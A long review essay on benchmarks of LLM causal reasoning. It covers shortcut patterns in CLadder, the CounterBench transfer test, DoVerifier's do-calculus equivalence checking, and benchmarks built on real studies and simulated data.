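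### Answers that two numbers give away

Clarke and colleagues reran the generator and obtained 9,866 new questions. GPT-5.5 did about equally well on these and on the four sets that Jin and colleagues had released, where it scored between 94.1% and 95.2%. Any earlier exposure to the released questions therefore gave it no measurable advantage. But the new questions could still share patterns with the released ones because they came from the same generator, so Clarke and colleagues looked for such patterns.

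Many questions about average treatment effects give the probability of an outcome without the treatment, then with it, and ask whether the treatment would increase the outcome. Clarke and colleagues plotted the first probability against the second for each question. After they separated the questions that said "increase" from those that said "decrease", simply comparing the two numbers divided the yes answers from the no answers almost perfectly. The same rule worked for questions about the effect of treatment on the treated, although some of them list seven probabilities and the rule uses only two.

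Comparing the two numbers is the correct method when a graph has no confounder, but a confounder can reverse the result. In the hospital example, the raw recovery rates favoured a drug that made recovery less likely. The rule would be useless on questions from a generator that often produced such reversals.

A question might instead list the recovery rates within each fever group. The first pair would then be 0.8 without the drug and 0.7 with it, and comparing them would give the right answer only because the drug harms both groups. If the drug raised recovery among high-fever patients from 0.3 to 0.6, the average effect would be (−0.1 + 0.3)/2 = +0.10, and comparing the first pair would give the wrong answer.

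Since the rule hardly ever fails on CLadder, the generator must seldom produce either situation. Its code suggests that this is because the settings for each story largely fix whether one variable raises or lowers another. The easy questions use consistent directions across all 37 stories with real words, and the hard questions systematically reverse them. A model can therefore often predict the answer from the story without using the numbers. This is a serious flaw in a test of causal reasoning, because a model that never adjusts for a confounder loses very few marks.

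The collider-bias questions follow an even simpler pattern, in which the answer is always no if the wording is "does X affect Y" and yes if it is "does X not affect Y". In one that Vamosi reproduces, talent and effort both help students get into elite institutions, the two have a correlation of −0.66 among those admitted, and the question is whether talent affects being hard-working. It doesn't, because the correlation arises only from looking at admitted students, among whom the less talented must have worked harder. The generator computes and prints the correlation but doesn't use it to determine the answer.

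To test how well such patterns alone could predict the answers, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs were the length of the question, the first, second and last probabilities, which of these was larger, and whether the text contained phrases such as "increase", "less likely" or "through". They trained it on part of the new set and tested it on the rest, then repeated this with different parts held out. The table compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model that the researchers did not train on these questions.

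| Query type | Questions | Random forest | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collider bias | 432 | 100.0% | 73.1% | 69.7% |
| Effect of treatment on the treated | 1,200 | 99.0% | 84.1% | 88.3% |
| Average treatment effect | 1,200 | 96.8% | 97.4% | 99.1% |
| Marginal | 1,200 | 93.8% | 90.2% | 98.8% |
| Explaining away | 1,200 | 92.2% | 97.3% | 98.3% |
| Correlation | 1,200 | 90.4% | 65.6% | 93.2% |
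| Natural indirect effect | 1,200 | 81.5% | 87.2% | 93.5% |
| Natural direct effect | 1,200 | 81.2% | 82.2% | 91.1% |
| Backdoor adjustment | 74 | 62.2% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 960 | 48.6% | 72.2% | 93.4% |
| All | 9,866 | 86.8% | 84.4% | 93.5% |

In an earlier check, Jin and colleagues found that replacing the nouns in CLadder's stories with nonsense words did not lower GPT-4's score, which was 63.1% with nonsense words and 62.3% with common-sense stories. This partly answers a concern in *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (2024), which called CLadder perhaps the most advanced causal test then available but suggested that models might already have learned which way an effect ran. However, the check could not have exposed the comparison rule, because it left the numbers, their order and the wording of the query unchanged.

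Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, looked for shortcuts more directly. They tried to predict the answers to 19 tests mainly from the words and pairs of adjacent words in each question. Their classifier did noticeably better than chance on nine of them, and by Clarke and colleagues' account CLadder was among the least exploitable. The two findings are compatible because Pacchiardi and colleagues used logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word and cannot express the rule "the first number is larger than the second", whereas the random forest received that comparison as an input.

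LLMs can learn these patterns too. Clarke and colleagues trained four open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and two sizes of OLMo) on CLadder's public questions, which the models had probably never seen before. All four models' scores on the new set rose from between 52.1% and 63.9% to above 80% after 2,000 training examples and above 94% after 16,000. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, improved about as fast as the largest, with 32 billion. The training used only the final yes or no, so the models got no practice in writing out a derivation. A 3-billion-parameter model is much more likely to have learnt rules of thumb than to have learnt to evaluate formulas with six or seven numbers in a single step.

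On average treatment effects, though, the four models already scored between 79.5% and 97.3% before this training. Comparing the two numbers is the obvious approach, and a model could try it without having seen CLadder. High scores on this type of question are therefore not evidence of causal reasoning or of contamination.

### Removing the graph, the numbers and single words

If a model reasons from the causal graph, deleting the graph should lower its score. Clarke and colleagues deleted the background conditions, the description of the graph, or both, and the accuracy of five frontier models fell by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. They then deleted the first probability, the second, or all the numerical information. They expected accuracy to drop to 50%, because nobody can calculate the answer without those numbers. Accuracy fell further than in the first test but stayed 11 to 21 points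 above chance.

The alarm question suggests that both results are weaker than they look. Without the description of the graph, the question still gives the chance of the alarm ringing for each combination of husband and wife, and the wife's behaviour for each choice her husband makes, so a reader could guess the arrows. A yes-or-no answer also needs only the sign of the effect. If the 8% is missing, the direct effect is 0.26 × (0.41 − p) + 0.24, where p is the missing probability, and this is positive for every possible p. If the 54% is missing, the answer is still yes unless the missing figure is 98% or more.

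A careful reasoner could therefore also stay well above 50% when one number is missing. Deleting all the numbers is a fairer test, but a model can still guess from the story that an alarm is more likely to ring if someone sets it. Such a guess relies on common sense rather than on causal inference or a trick learnt from CLadder.

The single-word experiment is harder to explain away. Clarke and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 marginal questions 100 times each, then deleted each token (a word or part of a word) in turn and asked each shortened version 100 times. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but got it wrong almost every time when they deleted "hard" from "hard-working". It answered a nearly identical question with different variable names correctly only 8% of the time, and deleting any one of many unimportant tokens raised this to nearly 100%.

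A sound calculation would not behave like that. But the researchers label these results "gpt-5.2", the name they use elsewhere for the model with reasoning switched off. In that mode GPT-5.2 scored 74.9% on marginal questions, against 99.1% with reasoning on. The deletion results may therefore reflect how the model guesses when it cannot work through a calculation, and the deletions would be worth repeating with reasoning on.

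### Whether the models rely on these patterns

Clarke and colleagues conclude that the strongest models most likely exploit superficial patterns learned from CLadder data in their training. Exposure is plausible, since copies of the questions have been online since 2023. In a 2025 paper on another test, CausalARC, Maasch and two co-authors noted that o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, produced CLadder-style output without being asked to. Newer models also score higher on CLadder, but better reasoning would raise their scores too.

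The scores by query type fit this explanation poorly. Collider-bias questions have the easiest pattern to learn, since the wording alone gives the answer, and the forest scored 100% on them. GPT-5.6 Sol got only 69.7% of them right with reasoning on, and GPT-5.2 got 58.6%. A model that had learned the generator's patterns should have learned this one. On deterministic counterfactuals, the forest did no better than chance, while GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning reached 93.4%, so the forest's features cannot account for the model's success there.

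Switching reasoning on also raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 76.3% to 91.7% and GPT-5.5's from 81.4% to 94.7%. A model that relied on rules that only compare two numbers should gain little from reasoning, because such comparisons don't need many steps. The extra text probably lets the models do calculations they cannot do in one step, though they might still be following subtler patterns that nobody has found. Clarke and colleagues have shown that a high score on CLadder can't establish causal reasoning, but they haven't shown that the best models lack it.

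### The transfer test on CounterBench

A model that can reason about causes should also do well on similar questions from a different generator. Clarke and colleagues tested this with CounterBench, a set of 1,200 counterfactual questions by Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025). Each question describes a chain or network of five to nine events with invented names, and asks whether the last event would occur if one or more earlier ones did not. Half the answers are yes. In nine tests, OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than guessing, while the random forest scored 79.1%.

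This would be the most damaging result in the paper if it holds, but that depends on how CounterBench decides which answers are right. One of its questions is whether Wrox would occur without Nuv. In this network, Nuv causes Druk, while the absence of Druk causes Plog, which in turn leads to Skrim. Either Skrim or Druk is enough to cause Zimb, which leads to Yurd and then to Wrox. The answer is yes, because without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog occurs, followed by Skrim, Zimb, Yurd and Wrox.

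This reasoning treats every event as occurring exactly when its stated causes do. In ordinary English, Nuv can cause Druk and Druk can still happen for some other reason. The questions rule out unmentioned factors, which favours the strict reading, but the reader has to infer the rest. In a test by Chen and colleagues, two PhD students with expertise in causal inference averaged 97.75% on 200 questions. Both students had first received practice examples and detailed guidelines and had discussed how to answer, whereas Clarke and colleagues prompted their models for a one-word answer.

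GPT-4o scored at chance level without special instructions, but much higher when prompted to write out its working. In Chen and colleagues' own experiments, its score without such instructions was 52.8%, almost the same as the 52.2% that Clarke and colleagues found. CausalCoT raised it to 75.8%. GPT-4o reached 89.4% with CoIn, a prompt whose worked examples turn the causal statements into AND, OR and NOT and then trace the consequences event by event.

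The one-word answer format does not fully explain the scores, because GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could reason before answering and still scored 50.3% and 52.1%. They may have misread the convention and given almost the same answer every time, which would produce about 50% on a balanced test. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of the five categories. Clarke and colleagues do not report how often their models said yes.

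Misreading is not a fully satisfying explanation either, because CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals use similar statements about what causes what, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 93.4% of those right. Its failure on CounterBench could mean that its skill is specific to CLadder, as Clarke and colleagues believe, or that something in the longer questions or the prompt caused the errors. Adding one sentence to the prompt, stating that each event occurs if and only if its listed causes do, would help distinguish these explanations.

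The forest's 79.1% is just as puzzling. Clarke and colleagues write that the forest "transfers" to CounterBench, which implies that they trained it on CLadder, but they never state the training set for this test. If they did train it on CLadder, it is hard to see what it could have learned there that would help on CounterBench. CounterBench most resembles CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, on which the forest scored 48.6%. It also contains few probabilities, so most of the forest's numerical inputs would be empty.

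The forest's score would be easier to explain if the forest was trained on CounterBench itself, because CounterBench seems to have its own shortcut. If a network uses only plain links ("V1 causes V2") and joint ones ("V1 and V2 together cause V3"), removing an event removes everything downstream of it, so the answer is always no. All five sample questions in Chen and colleagues' table of query types work this way. A yes requires an "or" or a "not" somewhere in the network. The forest's inputs included the presence of "or" and the length of the question. If the forest learned this shortcut from CounterBench, its score shows that CounterBench is also exploitable but is not evidence about transfer.

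The four open models that Clarke and colleagues trained on CLadder provide clearer evidence, but it complicates their argument. After training on 4,000 examples, these models rose from about 50% on CounterBench to between 59.2% and 71.5%, so they learned something from CLadder that also worked elsewhere, perhaps just the convention about causes. If similar exposure explained the frontier models' high CLadder scores, those models should also have beaten chance on CounterBench, and they did not. Clarke and colleagues infer that the frontier models use different features from the forest and the trained models. If they are right, the training experiment is weak evidence of how the frontier models got their scores.

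### Making generated tests harder to exploit

Every question generator has regularities that a model can learn, even when the questions are new. Some are easy to fix. For example, the comparison rule would stop working if CLadder included many more confounded questions in which adjustment reverses the answer. But Clarke and colleagues found other patterns that are hard to spot by reading the questions, and they doubt that simple fixes would remove them all. Keeping only the questions that the forest gets wrong would not work either, because a model could then succeed by reversing the forest's rules.

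Another option is to alter existing questions. *RE-IMAGINE* added a sentence that changes one of the probabilities stated in a CLadder question, for example raising the alarm's 8% to 25%, and recomputed the answer with code. The best Phi, Llama and GPT models tested lost about 20% of their accuracy. A model that compares the first two numbers would miss such a change, so the drop is some evidence that the models rely on the position of the numbers. But bad English may account for part of the loss, since one of the added sentences reads "given that alarm did not set by husband alarm set by wife".

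CausalARC is modelled on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a collection of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Its answers are grids too, which makes them much harder to guess than a yes or no. Each task comes from a fully specified structural causal model, so the examples can show what happens under observation, under an intervention or in a counterfactual case. Maasch and her co-authors chose random sampling partly so that models could not memorise the tasks. Random sampling alone would not be enough to prevent shortcuts, though, because CLadder also samples its questions at random. They reported that performance on CausalARC varied widely from task to task, even for a single model.

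Clarke and colleagues propose three remedies. The first is a generator realistic enough that any pattern in its questions also holds in the real world. They think this is unlikely to succeed unless the data come from real systems. Another is to keep the generator and all its output secret, as the organisers of some competitions between causal inference methods have done. Secrecy would prevent models from training on the questions, but it would also prevent outsiders from inspecting them. Clarke and colleagues read CLadder's public code to discover that wording alone determines the answers to the collider-bias questions.

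Their remaining proposal, the easiest to carry out, is to train a simple model on the public questions and report its score beside the LLM's. GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% on CLadder, only eight points above a random forest. The comparison is more useful when made separately for each type of query. GPT-5.5 with reasoning beat the forest by 45 points on deterministic counterfactuals but scored ten points below it on the effect of treatment on the treated, where comparing two numbers nearly always gives the right answer.

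## Checking a model's causal derivation with do-calculus

CLadder's yes-or-no answers are easy to guess. A formula is harder to guess, so marking the formula a model writes should give better evidence of causal reasoning. But two correct formulas can look different. In the hospital example, P(Y|do(X)) equals P(Y|X) if the nurses took temperatures after treatment, but not if they took them before. A program that only compares the text of an answer with a reference cannot tell these cases apart, because they differ in their causal graphs.

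*Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents DoVerifier, a program that uses the causal graph to check whether a model's expression is equivalent to the reference answer. It looks for a derivation that turns one expression into the other using do-calculus, three rules that Pearl published in 1995. In one example, the reference is P(F|do(B)) and a model writes P(F|do(C), do(A), do(B), D). The two are equal in the example's graph because setting A or C has no effect on F, and D carries no information about F once B is set. Measures of text similarity don't solve the problem of checking equivalence, since they can give a wrong answer a high score. BERTScore, which compares texts using a neural network's representations of the words, gives P(Y) a score of 0.91 out of 1 when the right answer is P(Y|X).

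Valid answers can often differ from the answer key. In *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026) used questions that ask for any one set of variables meeting a condition, such as removing confounding. In a sample they audited, 11 of 21 valid answers did not match the key.

### d-separation and the three rules

Each rule of do-calculus depends on a test called d-separation, which reads off a graph whether one variable can carry information about another. A path is any route between two variables along the arrows, in either direction. Observing a set of variables W blocks a path in either of two cases:

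- The path runs through a member of W as a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), with B in W.
- The path contains a collider (A → B ← C), and neither B nor anything downstream of B is in W.

If W blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given W in every distribution that fits the graph. When B is a collider, observing it opens the path instead of closing it, which is why talent and effort were correlated among admitted students in the CLadder question.

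*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) states the rules for sets of variables. Y is the outcome, S contains the variables we have already set by intervention, W contains the other variables we observe, and V is the part of the expression that each rule changes. S and W can be empty.

Rule 1, adding or dropping an observation: P(y|do(s), v, w) = P(y|do(s), w)

Rule 2, exchanging an action for an observation: P(y|do(s), do(v), w) = P(y|do(s), v, w)

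Rule 3, adding or dropping an action: P(y|do(s), do(v), w) = P(y|do(s), w)

All three require S and W together to d-separate Y from V, but each applies the test to a different altered graph. Every rule first deletes the arrows into S, since setting a variable cuts it off from its causes. Rule 1 deletes nothing more. Rule 2 also deletes the arrows out of V, which leaves only the back routes from V to Y, the ones that could make seeing V differ from setting it. Rule 3 instead deletes the arrows into V, which leaves the routes by which setting V could affect Y. (It spares any member of V that is an ancestor of something in W.)

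### A derivation on three variables

In the first hospital story, fever Z affects both the drug X and recovery Y, and the drug affects recovery. The adjustment formula follows in three steps:

P(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) × P(z|do(x))

P(z|do(x)) = P(z), by Rule 3

P(y|do(x), z) = P(y|x, z), by Rule 2

The first line is ordinary probability theory, which splits the patients by fever. For the second, delete the arrow into the drug, leaving X → Y ← Z. The only path from drug to fever runs through recovery, a collider that we are not observing, so giving someone the drug doesn't change the fever they arrived with. For the third, delete the arrow out of the drug, leaving X ← Z → Y, where observing fever blocks the only path. Substituting the last two lines into the first gives:

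P(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|x, z) × P(z)

The right-hand side contains no do, so the hospital can compute it from its records, and it gives the 0.45 found earlier.

In the second story, the drug (X) changes the fever (Z). The Rule 3 step now fails because the arrow from X to Z remains after the deletion. But Rule 2 applies directly to the original expression, because deleting the arrows out of X disconnects it from the other variables. Therefore P(y|do(x)) = P(y|x) = 0.65.

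### How DoVerifier searches

DoVerifier handles expressions that consist of a single conditional probability, such as P(Y|do(X), Z). It first puts them into a standard form so that the order of the terms doesn't matter. It then uses breadth-first search to look for a derivation from one expression to another. At each step, it tries every rule that could apply, runs the d-separation test on the altered graph, and queues any new expressions it reaches. It stops when it reaches the target expression, runs out of new ones, or hits a limit on the number of steps.

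This search is small. With one outcome and n variables in all, each of the other variables is either absent, observed or set, which makes 3ⁿ⁻¹ possible expressions. That is 27 for four variables and 19,683 for ten. Few steps should be necessary, too. Yvernes, Devijver and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Structure of Do-Calculus Reasoning via Derivation Graphs*, give a procedure for moving between equivalent probabilities that uses at most four applications of the rules. (A program that changes one variable at a time may need more.)

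This simple language has no sums or products, so it cannot express the first line of the hospital derivation. DoVerifier, as He and colleagues define it, therefore cannot check the adjustment formula.

### What it means to find no derivation

DoVerifier is sound, meaning that any derivation it returns is valid, so the two expressions are equal in every structural causal model with the given graph. Completeness is the converse, and it has two versions. The weaker version requires the search to find a derivation whenever the rules allow one, which DoVerifier does if it runs without a step limit. The stronger version requires that a derivation exist for every pair of expressions that are equal in all such models.

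He and colleagues claim the stronger version too, on the ground that do-calculus is complete. But the completeness theorem, which two groups proved in 2006, is narrower than that. It guarantees that if observational data can determine a causal effect, the rules lead to some formula for it. Freni, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions*, point out that this doesn't settle whether a particular formula is correct. Suppose that fever affects both treatment and recovery, as before, but the drug works only by changing a blood marker M. Adjusting for fever gives the right answer, and so does the "front-door" formula, which never mentions fever:

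P(y|do(x)) = Σ_m P(m|x) × Σ_x′ P(y|x′, m) × P(x′)

Freni and colleagues derive the front-door formula in seven steps, but the standard identification algorithm returns only the adjustment formula for the same kind of graph. A grader who accepted only that algorithm's output would mark a model's correct front-door answer wrong.

If a checker allows sums and products, derivations have no maximum length, because a derivation can always multiply an expression by a sum of probabilities that equals 1 and then remove that sum. Freni and colleagues prove that a systematic search will eventually find any derivation that exists, but the search can run forever when there is none. They know of no method that always stops with the right verdict, and suspect that there may not be one.

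A failed search can therefore mean that the formula is wrong, that the search stopped too early, or that the equality depends on a step the program cannot express. On a four-variable question, DoVerifier can search all 27 expressions, which rules out stopping too early. The failure still doesn't prove that the formula is wrong, because the equality may depend on a step the program cannot express.

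A single counterexample proves a causal formula wrong, but He et al. say that substituting numbers won't work for causal expressions because we rarely know the full probability distribution. Freni et al. get around this by generating random models that fit the graph. Their program computes both the formula and the true effect of the intervention in each model, and rejects the formula if they disagree. In one example, setting the treatment to 1 gives an average outcome of 1, but a formula that wrongly adjusts for a common effect of treatment and outcome gives −1/3. A formula that passes could still fail on other models, because the method's guarantee covers only the family of models that the program samples from.

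### Experiments on generated pairs and CLadder

He and colleagues first tested DoVerifier on more than 10,000 pairs of expressions. They drew random graphs of up to ten variables and produced each pair by applying one to four rules to a starting expression. With its search limited to five steps, DoVerifier had 100% precision and recall. This is a useful test for bugs, but the result was almost guaranteed, because the search used the same rules and could take one more step than the longest derivation. The set also contained no unequal pairs, so the test could not show whether DoVerifier accepts wrong answers.

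They then gave CLadder questions to four small open models. The prompt asked each model for a formal expression, a causal graph, its reasoning and a final yes or no. They compared the expression with CLadder's reference by exact match, by asking GPT-4o whether the two were equivalent, and by running DoVerifier with a limit of 20 steps. The last column comes from a further experiment with feedback.

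| Model | Exact match | GPT-4o as judge | DoVerifier | DoVerifier, after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 60% | 73% | 93% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 80% | 94% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88% | 66% | 90% | 98% |
| Gemma-7B-it | 80% | 58% | 84% | 87% |

DoVerifier recovered 36% of Mistral-7B's answers as correct, about six in seven of those that exact matching had rejected. It recovered 16% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers, but only 2% and 4% for the other two models, which mostly wrote their expressions in CLadder's format already. Most of the recovered answers involved exchanging an intervention for an observation. GPT-4o was a poor judge. It passed only 66% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers, although 88% matched the reference exactly, so it must have rejected many answers identical to the reference.

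The table cannot show how often DoVerifier accepts a wrong answer, because it counts an answer as correct if DoVerifier can derive it. This is a concern because the graph came from the model's own reply. If a model omits the arrow from fever to the drug, P(Y|X) and P(Y|do(X)) become equal in its graph, and DoVerifier would accept the recovery rate among treated patients as the recovery rate if everyone took the drug. Vaidya and colleagues prove that leaving out a single confounding arrow can reverse such a verdict even when the rest of a large graph is correct. CLadder states the correct graph in every question, so checking against that graph would have been safer.

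Vaidya and colleagues provide better evidence on false acceptances. They tested DoVerifier on 240 generated problems about identifying causal effects, each with an intended formula and a tempting wrong one. DoVerifier derived all 240 intended formulas and none of the wrong ones. They then sampled eight answers to each problem from a language model and selected the first that DoVerifier could prove, without giving DoVerifier the intended formula. Accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 49.6% when they took the first answer sampled. In the remaining 20% of problems, none of the eight answers had a proof, so every answer selected because DoVerifier had proved it was correct. One wrong formula per problem is a limited test, but the original experiments included no test of this kind.

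In the feedback experiment, He and colleagues checked each model's expression against its own graph, sent back a message about any apparent mistake and asked again. Scores rose by 3 to 20 percentage points. They acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the second attempt itself, since no comparison group retried without feedback. Some of the advice is also doubtful. If a model writes P(Y|do(X), Z) and Z is a confounder, one message suggests replacing Z with do(Z). But do(X) has already removed the arrow from Z to X, so there is no confounding by Z left for the change to remove.

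### What a verified expression is worth

DoVerifier compares a model's expression with the reference and supplies its own derivation between them, so it doesn't check the derivation that the model writes. In one of the two worked examples in the prompt, the expression only names the average treatment effect. The formula for calculating it appears under "reasoning", which DoVerifier doesn't use in the comparison. A model can therefore score well by recognising which quantity a question is about.

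Writing a correct causal expression seems to be much easier than answering the question. DoVerifier marked 73% of Llama-3.1-8B's expressions as correct, but the same model scored below 64% on Clarke and colleagues' yes-or-no questions before they trained it. Each of CLadder's query types has its own typical phrasing, so a model could learn to match phrases to expressions.

An equivalence check can also be too lenient. In a graph without confounding, P(Y|X) and P(Y|do(X)) are equal, so a model that never distinguishes observing X from intervening on it is still marked correct. Detecting this error requires test questions with graphs in which the two differ.

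He et al. note that some recent models score close to the maximum on CLadder, where exact matching may be good enough. Equivalence checking should matter more on larger graphs, which have many more correct expressions, but DoVerifier's lack of support for sums and products is also most limiting there.

This kind of check cannot show whether the graph is correct. If a hospital's graph wrongly had the nurses taking temperatures after treatment, DoVerifier would accept P(Y|X), and the hospital would adopt a harmful drug based on a valid proof. The check also cannot show whether the model used its formula to reach its answer. A model could write the adjustment formula from memory and then answer "yes" because the second number in the question was larger than the first.

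## Causal questions from published studies, raw data and open-ended scenarios

A researcher who wants to know whether a new law raised turnout has a spreadsheet and some notes on its columns, but not the causal graph that CLadder's questions supply. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) tests this kind of work with 173 questions on 138 real datasets, taken from 85 research papers and four textbooks. For each question, a system has to specify a research design, then estimate the effect and its standard error. The benchmark scores the two parts separately, because a system can choose a sound design but make a coding error, or calculate correctly from a bad design.

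### Choosing a research design

One question uses a randomised trial, and the other 172 use four designs that researchers rely on when they can't run a trial. The table shows how often GPT-5, with reasoning switched on, named the right design and how often it got the whole specification right.

| Design | How it isolates the effect | Questions | Right design | Right specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
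| Difference-in-differences | Compares the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated one | 67 | 82.1% | 25.4% |
| Regression discontinuity | Compares cases just above and just below a cutoff that determines who gets the treatment | 44 | 93.2% | 38.6% |
| Conditional exogeneity | Adjusts for measured confounders, as in the first hospital story | 39 | 76.9% | 28.2% |
| Instrumental variable | Uses something that changes the treatment and affects the outcome only through it | 22 | 86.4% | 27.3% |

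GPT-5 chose the right design for 84.4% of the 173 questions but gave a fully correct specification for only 30.1%. Sawarni and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in the details of a design rather than in recognising its general type.

The drop looks more dramatic than it is because a specification has to pass six checks at once. GPT-5 passed 84.4% of the checks on the design, 95.4% on the outcome, 80.3% on the treatment, 87.9% on details such as the cutoff, 69.9% on the control variables and 61.3% on the type of causal quantity. If these errors were independent, about 24% of specifications would pass all six. The most common error was naming the wrong causal quantity, such as the average effect over everyone instead of over the people who got the treatment.

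### One question, two scores

One of the questions is whether voting in a local election in November 2007 made people more likely to vote in a primary in January 2008. Comparing people who voted in November with those who didn't would be misleading, because habitual voters turn out for both elections. But before the November election, a campaign had sent mailings to randomly chosen households. Because this random mailing changed who voted in November, it can serve as an instrument.

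A correct specification names the instrumental-variable design, the columns for the mailing and the two votes, and the fact that the mailing was a random encouragement. It must also say that the result is a local average treatment effect (LATE), the average effect among people whose November vote the mailing changed. With Z for the mailing, D for voting in November and Y for voting in January:

LATE = Cov(Y, Z) / Cov(D, Z)

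For a single mailing and a control group, this is the difference in January turnout between the two groups divided by the difference in November turnout. In an invented example, the mailing raises November turnout from 30% to 35% and January turnout from 20% to 21%, so the LATE is 0.01/0.05 = 0.20.

Suppose the reference answer is 0.20 with a standard error of 0.05, and a system answers 0.25 with the same standard error. The system does reasonably well on estimation, because its error is 25%, its estimate lies within the reference's 95% confidence interval (about 0.10 to 0.30), and both intervals exclude zero. If it had called the quantity an average treatment effect, it would fail on specification even with the same estimate. The label matters because 0.20 does not measure the effect for people who would have voted in November anyway or stayed at home despite the mailing.

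However, the question's wording may have helped GPT-5 choose the right design. It refers to people "whose November 2007 turnout is changed by the study's experimental encouragement", which almost defines a LATE.

GPT-5 did much better on estimation than on specification. Its median error was 15.8%, and 82% of its estimates fell within the reference interval. At least half of its answers must therefore have combined an acceptable estimate with a failed specification. This would happen if a quantity was mislabelled, or if a noisy study had an interval wide enough to include the estimates from several designs. The marking can also be lenient. To allow for confusion between percentages and proportions, the program can multiply an estimate by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100 and keep the version closest to the reference, so an estimate that is ten times too large can also be accepted.

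### Published findings as the answer key

Questions based on real studies don't come from a question generator, so a model can't exploit a pattern like the one between the first two numbers in a CLadder question. But the studies appeared in leading journals, and a model may have read their conclusions in training. Sawarni and colleagues don't discuss this among the benchmark's limitations. One of their results suggests that memory is not enough for a high score. GPT-5 chose the wrong design more often on conditional-exogeneity questions than on any other type, even though all 39 come from textbooks, whose datasets many courses reuse. Altering the data would be a better test. If someone reversed the outcome column, a model that analysed the data would report the opposite effect, while one that remembered the paper might not.

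The answer key also depends on judgement. The mailing is a valid instrument only if it affected January turnout solely by getting people to vote in November. The letter might also have affected January turnout directly by convincing some people that voting matters, and the data cannot rule this out. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that a dataset may support several defensible designs, but their benchmark accepts only one. It is more flexible about control variables, accepting any set that includes the necessary ones and leaves out those known to cause bias. A high score therefore shows agreement with an expert's defensible choice, but not necessarily with the true effect.

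### Simulated data and the effect of running code

Simulated data have a known true effect. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses structural causal models to generate 75 datasets of more than 500 rows each for a benchmark called CausalPitfalls. The benchmark has 15 challenges in six categories: confounding, interventions, counterfactuals, mediation, working out causal structure, and applying results to new populations. Each challenge has five questions that give progressively fewer hints. For Simpson's paradox, the reversal seen in the hospital table, the easiest question names the confounder and tells the model to adjust for it, while the hardest only asks whether the treatment affects the outcome.

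Ten models answered in two ways, either by reading the raw data in the prompt or by writing code to analyse it and interpreting the output. Writing code raised scores substantially in every category and narrowed the differences between models. Much of this gain probably comes from better arithmetic, because the easier questions require adjusted rates with 95% confidence intervals, which few statisticians could work out by reading 500 rows. The scores with code are therefore the better guide to causal reasoning, although Du and colleagues describe the version without code as a test of a model's intrinsic causal reasoning.

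Du and colleagues also simulated a drink whose brand name had no effect on health, and gave models the same data under two names. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called the drink beneficial when it was named HealthPlus and harmful when it was named UltraSugar, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it beneficial every time, regardless of the name or the data. Each model was right in two of the four cases.

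Variable names are a legitimate source of information in causal analysis because, as in the hospital example, it is impossible to tell from the numbers alone what to adjust for. A model should use its knowledge of the variables to choose the adjustment, then estimate the effect from the data. GPT-4o and Gemini instead guessed the effect from the name.

### When the right answer is to abstain

Some questions cannot be answered from the available data, and a careful analyst should decline to answer them. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) is a benchmark that rewards models for declining such questions. It generates its own data because a model may remember results from published datasets. A program draws a causal graph, has an LLM name the variables and write a story around them, checks the story against the graph, and generates a table of data from a structural causal model. The program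 often replaces an important variable with several noisy measurements and supplies its true values for only a few rows. This makes the effect harder to estimate but never changes whether it is identifiable.

In one of these scenes, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. The permeability of the subsoil, which nobody has measured, affects both. The system has to list the variables an analyst must not adjust for when estimating the average effect of irrigation on erosion, or answer that the effect is not identifiable.

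The subsidy is an instrument, like the mailing in the voting study. But the voting question was about the effect on people whose behaviour the mailing changed, whereas this one is about the average effect over all farms. The graph alone does not identify that average, so the right response is to abstain. An economist who assumed that irrigation has the same effect on every farm could calculate an answer, so abstaining is correct only under the stated assumptions.

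The marking rule prevents a system from scoring well by always abstaining. The system gets the mark if both it and the answer key abstain, but not if only one does. If neither abstains, the program marks the content of the system's answer.

Leban and colleagues tested twelve models that could write and run code on a realistic exam of 100 tasks and a harder one of 200. The pass rates below cover the tasks marked right or wrong, including those where the right answer was to abstain. The overall score combines these pass rates with errors in numerical answers, and a lower score is better.

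| Model | Pass rate, realistic exam | Pass rate, hard exam | Overall score, hard exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 73.0% | 0.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 85.4% | 0.63 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 90.4% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 69.0% | 1.42 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2% | 47.4% | 1.59 |

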